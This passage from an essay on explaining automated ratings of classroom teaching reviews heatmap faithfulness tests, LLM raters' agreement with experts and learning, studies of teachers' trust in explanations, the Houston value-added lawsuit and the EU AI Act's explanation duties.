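Construct relevance remains unchecked, but Bueno and colleagues print a few randomly picked examples of the chosen sentences. Those that only SHAP selected include "635." and "1, 2, 3.", while those that only the language models selected include "You think it's not a polygon because it has a curved side." The language models' selection looks much more like feedback. A few sentences without context prove little, but they fit the pattern in the deletion results, where deleting the more plausible choices affected the fine-tuned scorers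 less.

Who spoke a selected sentence is also weak evidence of its relevance. Teachers spoke 70% of the sentences in the test segments and 74% of those that SHAP selected, so teachers were only slightly overrepresented. Xu and colleagues found that teacher talk alone could predict most ratings, even ones about what students do. A scoring model can therefore rate student participation from the teacher's words, and its heatmap would then shade the teacher's lines even though the rating is supposed to depend on the students.

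### The attention layer nobody tested

The fine-tuned scorers in this study are nearly ideal for testing an attention heatmap because their pooling attention gives each sentence exactly one weight. The researchers could delete the ten sentences with the largest weights and compare the change in score with the 0.33 points for sentences chosen by SHAP with BERT large and the 0.08 points for random sentences.

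Because the final step is linear, the group could also calculate each sentence's contribution directly and check how closely the attention weights follow it. This would take far less computation than the rest of the study, which used 322 hours of GPU time, mostly on the language models.

Even if the heatmap did well on this test, it would not be useful here, because the ratings it explains are nearly constant. The test would be more valuable on a scorer that predicts ratings well.

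### Scores that belong to the whole lesson

Better models exist for scoring the same transcripts. In *Measuring Teaching with LLMs*, Hardy (2025) trained models to predict 25 ratings at once (12 from CLASS and 13 from Mathematical Quality of Instruction) from the sentences teachers spoke. The best models' scores correlated with human ratings at more than 0.65 on the CLASS items, and on the mathematics items they agreed with human raters better than the average rater did. The CLASS correlation covers many dimensions, so it is not directly comparable with the results for Quality of Feedback.

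Hardy's models update their ratings with each new utterance, which makes it possible to see where the variation in scores comes from. Hardy divided the variance among six levels: teachers, lessons, stages of a lesson, shorter stretches called chapters, utterances and sentences. The share for a level h is

ρₕ = σₕ² / (sum of the variances at all levels, including the residual)

If utterances account for a large share of the variation in a score, the score fluctuates as the teacher speaks, whereas a large share for lessons means it stays fairly steady within a lesson but differs between lessons.

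Early in training, utterances accounted for a substantial share. As training continued, the lessons' share grew and the scores depended less on local context. Models that agreed better with human raters also tended to give steadier scores, especially on CLASS.

Individual utterances still matter. If a scorer's rating is 2 plus four times the share of questions that ask for a reason, a lesson where 10 of 40 questions do so is rated 3.0, and a lesson where 2 of 40 do is rated 2.2. The 0.8 difference between the lessons comes entirely from individual questions, but deleting one of the ten that ask for a reason from the first lesson lowers its rating by only about 0.08.

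A heatmap of such a scorer could correctly shade all ten questions, but a teacher should read them as examples of a pattern, because none of them determined the rating. The most useful fact about the second lesson is that 38 questions did not ask for a reason, and a heatmap that highlights a few influential lines would not make this clear. Showing the proportion of questions that asked for a reason would be simpler and more informative.

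Hardy's finding also makes deletion tests harder to interpret. Removing ten highlighted lines may have little effect because the explanation is wrong, because the scorer gives every lesson nearly the same rating, or because it draws on evidence throughout the lesson. Comparing the result with random removals helps identify a wrong explanation, and checking the spread of the scorer's ratings helps identify a scorer that rates every lesson alike. If the scorer draws on evidence throughout the lesson, a correct explanation can still fail a test that requires a large change in the rating.

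Hardy suggests applying integrated gradients to sentence vectors, because a whole sentence means more to a reader than the word fragments most language models use. Hardy does not test this in the paper, and cautions that the models are not ready for high-stakes use.

### Agreement with raters and with student learning

A scoring model that agrees with human raters may still not identify teaching that helps students learn. Researchers estimate a teacher's effect on learning with value-added measures, which compare students' test results with those predicted from their earlier results and other characteristics. In Hardy's 2025 study, models that agreed better with raters also agreed better with value-added measures when all their ratings were taken together, but not on individual items. The overall pattern is encouraging, but it offers little support for a heatmap that explains a single item,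 such as Questioning.

General-purpose language models did worse. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 of them rate NCTE transcripts on seven aspects of teaching and learning. The models' ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with human experts' ratings. Each model's ratings of different aspects also correlated more strongly with each other than the experts' did, which suggests that the models relied on a general impression of good teaching.

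The models often gave higher ratings to classes that learned less. Combining models did not help. When Hardy and Kim counted only the cases in which all the models in a group agreed, or gave more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, the relation between ratings and learning often got worse. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so a school could not expect to solve the problem by trying other prompts.

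Value-added measures are noisy, and they cover a teacher's whole year rather than 15 minutes of teaching, so a rating can be correct for one segment and still predict the year's results poorly. But noise alone would not make the models agree with one another so much more than they agree with experts.

Errors that models share are the main concern for explanations. If three language models give a lesson a 2 and quote the same exchange, they may agree only because they were trained on similar data, so their agreement may not confirm the rating. The quoted exchange could be what led them all to a wrong rating.

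### Attention that matches human evidence

Some of the most attractive results for attention come from written comments about teaching. For *TeachPro*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 12,777 student reviews of professors, averaging about 85 words each. Annotators rated each comment as negative, neutral or positive on five aspects of teaching and marked the words that justified each rating. The model has a separate query, and therefore a separate set of attention weights, for each aspect, so each rating can have its own heatmap instead of sharing one.

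Wang and colleagues evaluated the weights by comparing the 20% of tokens with the most attention to the passages the annotators had marked. By the end of training, about 80% of these tokens fell within the marked passages, up from 50 to 60% early on. The number of tokens in both sets, divided by the number in either, reached about 0.7 to 0.8. Both results are possible only if the annotators marked roughly a fifth of each comment on average, so random tokens would have matched about 20% of the time.

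Such heatmaps would look convincing, and they match the annotators' evidence far better than chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the annotated evidence increasingly supports the model's decisions, but they did not delete any of the highlighted words to see whether the predictions changed. DeYoung and colleagues' results for medical trials showed that attention can match the annotators well and still fail that test.

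Wang and colleagues found that the share of marked words that attention covered fell slightly during training. They suggest that the model was dropping words of little value for its predictions, but this explanation has the same gap, since only a removal test could establish it.

The model's design may also explain part of the agreement. The paper's abstract describes the annotations as an input to the part of the model that forms the queries, but the method section describes snippets that the system selects automatically. If the marked passages did help to form the queries, the high attention on them is less surprising.

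In *Do Deep Neural Nets Display Human-like Attention in Short Answer Scoring?*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the words that mattered to neural models scoring short answers with those that mattered to human graders. They found some overlap, whether or not the model and the graders agreed on the quality of the answer. A teacher therefore cannot infer that a score is right just from seeing that the highlighted words are sensible.

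The evidence people cite for a score may not show how they reached it either. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, examine whether the passages people cite for a grade reflect how they arrived at it or justify it afterwards. This matters for comparisons with human highlights, such as Hou and colleagues' comparison of the evidence that language models and raters chose for Questioning. A model that matches a rater's highlights may be matching a justification the rater constructed after choosing a score.

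### Talk moves and essays

The model in Wang's 2024 study of talk moves used 59,874 student utterances from 567 mathematics lessons. It gave each utterance, paired with the one before it, one of five labels. In a deletion test, all three gradient methods beat random deletion, which is good evidence that gradients can identify influential words in short exchanges.

The test covered only utterances that the model had labelled correctly, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. The comparison with random deletion is still valid, but it excludes the 22% of utterances that the model got wrong, where a teacher would most need a reliable explanation. The researchers also hope that such explanations will foster teachers' trust, but they did not measure it.

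*AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) used integrated gradients to rank the words in essays by importance, then removed the least important ones first. With a quarter of the words removed, a BERT scorer kept at least 95% of its agreement with human graders, measured by quadratic weighted kappa (QWK). Other scorers maintained their agreement with even more words removed, although the remaining text was no longer grammatical.

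On a heatmap, this is like deleting the palest words and finding that the score barely changes. To judge whether the ranking deserves credit, a researcher would also need to know how much the score changes when random words are deleted. A scorer that ignores grammar may give a similar score after losing almost any quarter of an essay. The paper focuses mainly on this insensitivity because a student could get a similar score for a list of disconnected words. If a classroom scorer behaved the same way, a heatmap might highlight a few phrases associated with good teaching even though the scorer ignored whether they formed a real exchange.

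*My Teacher Thinks The World Is Flat! Interpreting Automatic Essay Scoring Mechanism* (2020) also uses integrated gradients and rejects attention for this purpose, because attention covers only one of the possible paths from input to output. Its attributions add up to the essay's score because an empty essay should get 0. Classroom ratings have no such natural baseline.

*Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments* (2025) describes AnalyticScore, a system for scoring short answers. It identifies explicit elements in the responses, turns each response into features that people can read, and bases the score on those features. A student can dispute whether an answer contains a particular element, which is much easier than disputing the colors on a heatmap. Quality of Feedback would be harder to break down in this way, because the same "Are you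 sure?" can prompt a student to think again or simply signal that the answer was wrong.

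## What teachers do with highlighted utterances

A deletion test shows how a score changes when utterances are removed, but not how teachers respond to the utterances a heatmap highlights. Most studies of this response test whether explanations make people trust a system more, which helps only if the system is trustworthy. Suppose a teacher sees 20 automated ratings, 10 right and 10 wrong, and accepts 5 of each. With a heatmap beside every rating, the teacher accepts 8 of each. A questionnaire would record a large gain in trust, although the teacher is no better at telling right ratings from wrong ones.

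Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, use two measures that make this visible:

justified positive trust = share of the model's correct predictions that a person expects to be correct

justified negative trust = share of the model's wrong predictions that a person expects to be wrong

In the example, justified positive trust rises from 50% to 80% and justified negative trust falls from 50% to 20%, so their sum stays the same. A study can detect misplaced trust only if it shows people something they should not trust, such as a wrong rating or an explanation that misrepresents what the model did.

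### What studies with teachers have measured

*Using explainable AI to unravel classroom dialogue analysis* (Wang, Bian and Chen, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the heatmap proposal. In it, 59 trainee teachers first analysed classroom dialogue with AI models that gave no explanations. Then 30 of them, chosen at random, received explanations as well, while the other 29 continued without. The group with explanations reported significantly more trust in the models and more willingness to use them, and the two groups' cognitive load did not differ significantly. The abstract mentions no wrong explanations and no measure of whether participants could spot the models' mistakes, so the result does not show that explanations made the teachers' trust more accurate.

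Wang and Chen (2024) report a similar gain in trust in a study where seven science and mathematics teachers said they were satisfied with the explanations. In *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Collaborative Argumentation Analysis* (2024), the same pair plan an experiment to measure users' knowledge of the model as well as their trust. Their explanations are coloured bar charts showing how much each word supported or opposed a label, such as "claim" or "evidence". The model gets about 79% of these labels right, so the planned experiment could include enough wrong labels to test whether the charts help people catch them.

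In *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers' Trust and Acceptance*, Feldman-Maggor, Cukurova and colleagues (2025) had 41 practising chemistry teachers each judge several types of explanation. They measured how well the teachers understood the explanations, how much they trusted the system and whether they accepted its recommendations. The three measures were positively correlated. Teachers also found explanations based on subject knowledge easier to understand than ones based on data. An attention heatmap is probably data-based, since it displays numbers from inside the model. A sentence such as "Most of your questions asked students to recall a definition" would be closer to an explanation based on subject knowledge.

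This finding is useful for design but also worrying. If teachers trust what they understand, a clear but false explanation may earn more trust than an accurate one that is hard to follow. The abstract does not report that anyone was shown a false explanation, so this possibility remains open.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Me Why*, built a dialogue system that advises teachers on students' problem behaviour. It is not a scorer, but it explains itself by quoting evidence, much as a heatmap is meant to do. After finding the turn in the conversation that most increased the probability of its advice, the system scores each of the teacher's sentences in that turn:

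score = log P(advice | this sentence alone) − log P(advice | the other sentences without it)

The system shows the highest-scoring sentence and has the language model write an explanation around it. In a technical test, this sentence matched evidence marked by two experts 77.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for sentences chosen by leave-one-out scores.

Twenty-two pre-service teachers then tried the system. They first diagnosed five cases without explanations and filled in a six-item trust questionnaire, scored from 6 to 30. For five more cases, 12 of them received explanations and 10 did not. Median trust rose from 17 to 19 in the group with explanations and stayed at 18 in the other. The difference in gains was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but the groups were small and two points is a modest change.

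Fan and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong explanations, but some participants may have seen poor ones, since the quoted sentence did not match the experts' evidence in about 22% of the technical test. They report only overall trust, so we cannot tell whether participants trusted good explanations more than poor ones. They also acknowledge that self-reported trust does not show whether teachers made better decisions.

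The other study from 2026, *Examining Trust in AI*, analysed what teacher candidates said and did while using CERMI, a dashboard that provides AI-generated feedback. Their trust depended largely on whether they could understand and verify the feedback. They questioned its accuracy and whether it could reflect the complexity of a classroom, but raised fairness less often. The conference abstract gives no sample size and does not mention testing the candidates with deliberately wrong feedback. Their interest in verification is still encouraging, because people who check feedback against the lesson may find errors.

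### When people see something wrong

Akula and Zhu tested people's judgement more directly, using 180 people from a university's psychology subject pool, divided into nine groups. Everyone saw photographs of birds and a model's guesses at the species. Five groups also saw heatmaps of the image regions that mattered, each group's produced by a different method. Three groups saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none.

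The groups that saw heatmaps were not significantly better than the group that saw no explanations at predicting when the model would be right or wrong. Two other kinds of explanation worked significantly better than heatmaps. One described how much a concept, such as stripes, had mattered, and the other showed what change to the image would have produced a different answer. In another test, people who saw heatmaps were no better than people who saw no explanations at telling which of three models was most reliable.

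The paper's title is broader than its results. Its "attention" maps came from gradients, removing parts of the image and similar methods, not from attention weights. With about 20 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The results are a reason to doubt that highlighting helps people judge a model, though the experiment used bird photographs, which are very different from lesson transcripts.

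Swamy, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Trusting the Explainers*, showed educators explanations that the researchers knew to be wrong. Their models predicted from click records whether students would pass university courses. For each course, educators compared three unlabelled explanations: one from SHAP, one from LIME and one in which the researchers had deliberately presented signs of passing as signs of failing. After five pilot interviews, 21 educators each judged two courses and chose the explanation they agreed with most. The reported percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

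| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with classroom teaching | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis, online | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics, online | 0 | 9 | 2 |

Twenty-one educators who taught technical subjects at university each chose an explanation for two courses. They chose the deliberately wrong one 12 times out of 42, when picking at random would have given 14, and only three educators chose the same method for both courses. Despite their technical background, they could not reliably spot the wrong explanation. However, the sample is small, and the wrong explanation probably contained some sensible material because the researchers had adapted it from a real method.

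There is only weak evidence for Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that educators preferred explanations that matched their existing beliefs. Before seeing any explanations, the educators ranked the features they thought mattered most, and these rankings agreed with the explanation they later chose in only about 26% of cases.

A much larger experiment tested whether teachers correct wrong scores. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10. Each of the student's five answers was already marked correct or incorrect, so the fair score was easy to work out. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that the proposed score came from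 a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

When the proposed score was too low, teachers' own scores differed from the fair score by about 1.4 points on average if they thought a colleague had proposed the low score and 1.6 if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too high, it made no significant difference whether teachers thought a colleague or an AI had proposed it. The effect of attributing low scores to an AI was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

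A head teacher reviewing an automated score of 2 for Questioning might defer to it in the same way. The experiment concerned students' work, and its participants saw no explanations, so it didn't test whether a heatmap would help. A heatmap could increase deference if it made the scorer look more competent, because teachers' views of the grader's ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the AI label's effect on harsh scores. This is a guess, since Goulas and colleagues asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen their scores.

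Other research also finds that trust and understanding can diverge. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (2023) describes work by Warren and colleagues on counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed a decision. People trusted a system more when it gave these explanations than when it gave causal ones, but both kinds improved their predictions of the system's decisions equally. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) reports that junior high school students thought a grade was fairer when it came with an explanation, whether an AI or a teacher had given the grade. Neither result shows that an explanation people like better also helps them notice mistakes.

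A classroom experiment could test whether heatmaps lead teachers to accept wrong ratings, and whether the heatmaps' faithfulness matters. Researchers could show each teacher 20 rated segments, half with ratings that trained observers agree are wrong. Half of the segments in each set would come with a heatmap that had passed a removal test, and the rest with shading on random lines. A control group would see no heatmaps or shading. If teachers who saw shading accepted more of the wrong ratings than the control group did, the shading would be creating misplaced trust. If both kinds of shading had the same effect, faithfulness would not be affecting teachers' decisions.

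### Rereading one's own lesson

A poor heatmap does much less harm when a teacher is reviewing a lesson privately. *Enhancing a Visual Learning Analytics Platform for Synchronous Online Mathematics Instruction* (Lo and Chen, 2025) describes research in which watching and analysing video helped teachers reflect on their work, but notes that teachers may struggle to find the relevant events. A heatmap could narrow the search to ten utterances. The teacher can skip an instruction such as "Turn to page 12", but may find it worthwhile to reread a student's explanation that the teacher cut short, even if it had no effect on the score.

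The case for an imperfect heatmap is strongest when teachers review the highlighted utterances themselves, because the heatmap only has to pick out moments worth a second look and the teacher decides what each one means. Swamy and colleagues interviewed 21 educators, who disagreed about which explanations to trust, but 18 of them suggested at least one way to improve a course. For example, some saw that the time students needed to answer quiz questions correctly mattered late in the course, and suggested easier questions as a warm-up. The researchers did not test whether such ideas improved the courses, or whether a random list of features would have prompted as many.

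The evidence for automated feedback in general is better. Qu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ClassMind*, cite a randomised trial on a large mentoring platform in which automated feedback led instructors to build more on students' contributions and talk less. The trial shows that teachers can benefit from software that draws their attention to how they talk. However, the feedback came from an analysis of the instructors' language rather than from a coloured transcript, so the trial is not evidence that heatmaps work.

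Qu and colleagues also surveyed 75 teachers in the United States. Ninety percent had formal observations between once a year and twice a semester, and 45% said the biggest problem with observation was too little time for feedback and discussion. A private tool could provide some of that feedback. But 52% were uncomfortable with AI analysing interactions between students and teachers, and 68% were concerned about privacy. Some of them might accept a heatmap that only they could see but refuse one that went to the head teacher.

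Even in private use, a heatmap can cause harm by repeatedly leaving out the same parts of lessons. In Whitehill and LoCasale-Crouch's word-count model, "we" counted for much more than a question mark. A teacher who reviewed ten highlighted lines from each of 20 lessons could read 200 lines selected largely because they contained "we" and seldom see a student's answer.

A designer can reduce these risks by labelling the lines "worth rereading", leaving out the rating and including some student talk regardless of its weight. A useful study would also compare the heatmap with simpler options. One group of teachers could get the ten darkest lines, a second group ten random lines and a third group ten random questions. Coaches who did not know each teacher's group could then judge the teachers' notes. If the notes were equally good across groups, the benefit would come from rereading, and the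 school would not need the scorer.

### Contesting a rating at work

If a school uses the rating to decide whether to renew a contract, a false explanation of the rating can do serious harm. Suppose the heatmap shades three recall questions, and the teacher argues at the hearing that they were a deliberate warm-up. If the low rating really came from student answers that the transcript marked as inaudible, the teacher has defended the wrong part of the lesson and the error remains uncorrected. The evaluator may also be more confident in the rating because the heatmap appeared to explain it.

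Teachers in the Houston Independent School District faced a related problem with value-added scores, which were based on their students' test results. The district bought the scores from SAS, a private company that kept its method secret. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of teachers rated ineffective. The teachers' union and nine teachers sued.

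In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered whether teachers could meaningfully challenge the scores. The district had given them a general description of the method, instructions for reading their reports and a list of the students linked to them. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information, and the union's expert failed even with much more access to the computer code. Neither the district nor a contractor checked the scores. Correcting one teacher's score would have meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which could have changed everyone else's.

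The judge relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory's samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had ruled that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required that the controllers have a chance to test the samples themselves. The judge agreed with the Houston teachers that the same principle applied to their scores. If an algorithm's secrecy made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the employment policy rather than make the company publish its code.

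The judge let the procedural claim go forward because the teachers could not check how their scores were calculated, but this was not a final judgment against the district. The judge ruled for the district on all the other claims, including the claim that the scores were too flawed to be a rational way to evaluate teachers. The law allowed what the opinion calls "blunt tools", so the district could use even a poor measure of teaching.

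The parties settled in October 2017. Loewus (2017) reports in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* that the district agreed to pay $237,000 in legal fees and to stop using "unverifiable" value-added scores as grounds for dismissal. It had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

A lesson rating could be easier to check than a value-added score. A trained scorer's prediction for a segment depends only on that segment, so a school could correct a teacher's transcript and rescore it without changing anyone else's rating. The school would have to keep the recording, the transcript and the exact version of the scorer. A heatmap cannot replace access to these because, like the general information Houston gave its teachers, it describes a result without letting teachers reproduce it. A successful check would show only that the school had calculated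 the rating correctly, so the teacher would still need a trained observer to judge whether the rating was fair.

People who review a rating may also adjust their own judgement to fit it. The Houston teachers alleged that supervisors had to align their ratings of classroom practice with the value-added scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the judge found a genuine dispute about the facts. A school that wants a second opinion on an automated rating should therefore have the observer score the lesson before seeing the rating or the heatmap.

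### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" uses, which it lists in Annex III. *EU AI Omnibus* (2026) includes employee evaluation among them. A scorer that a school uses to evaluate its teachers would therefore normally count as high-risk, but a tool that only the teacher uses for reflection probably would not, because the category depends on the system's intended use.

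The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, ensure that it keeps logs and give users enough information to interpret its output. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of relying too much on the output. An employer must assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. None of these duties requires a heatmap, and a heatmap alone would not fulfil them.

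Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in a regulation that was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk uses in Annex III. The delay covers the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk, set their technical requirements and assign duties to providers and employers.

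Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. If a teacher lost a post, the school would have to explain how much the rating counted and what else it considered, and a heatmap shows neither. The article sets no test of faithfulness, so it leaves open whether a school could comply by giving a plausible explanation that misreports what the scorer did.

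It is unclear whether teachers can use this right yet. Article 86 is not in the delayed sections, and ComplexDiscovery (2026) reports that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not move, so on that reading the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027. A school could argue that it does not have to give an explanation before then, so a teacher dismissed in the meantime cannot count on getting one under the Act.
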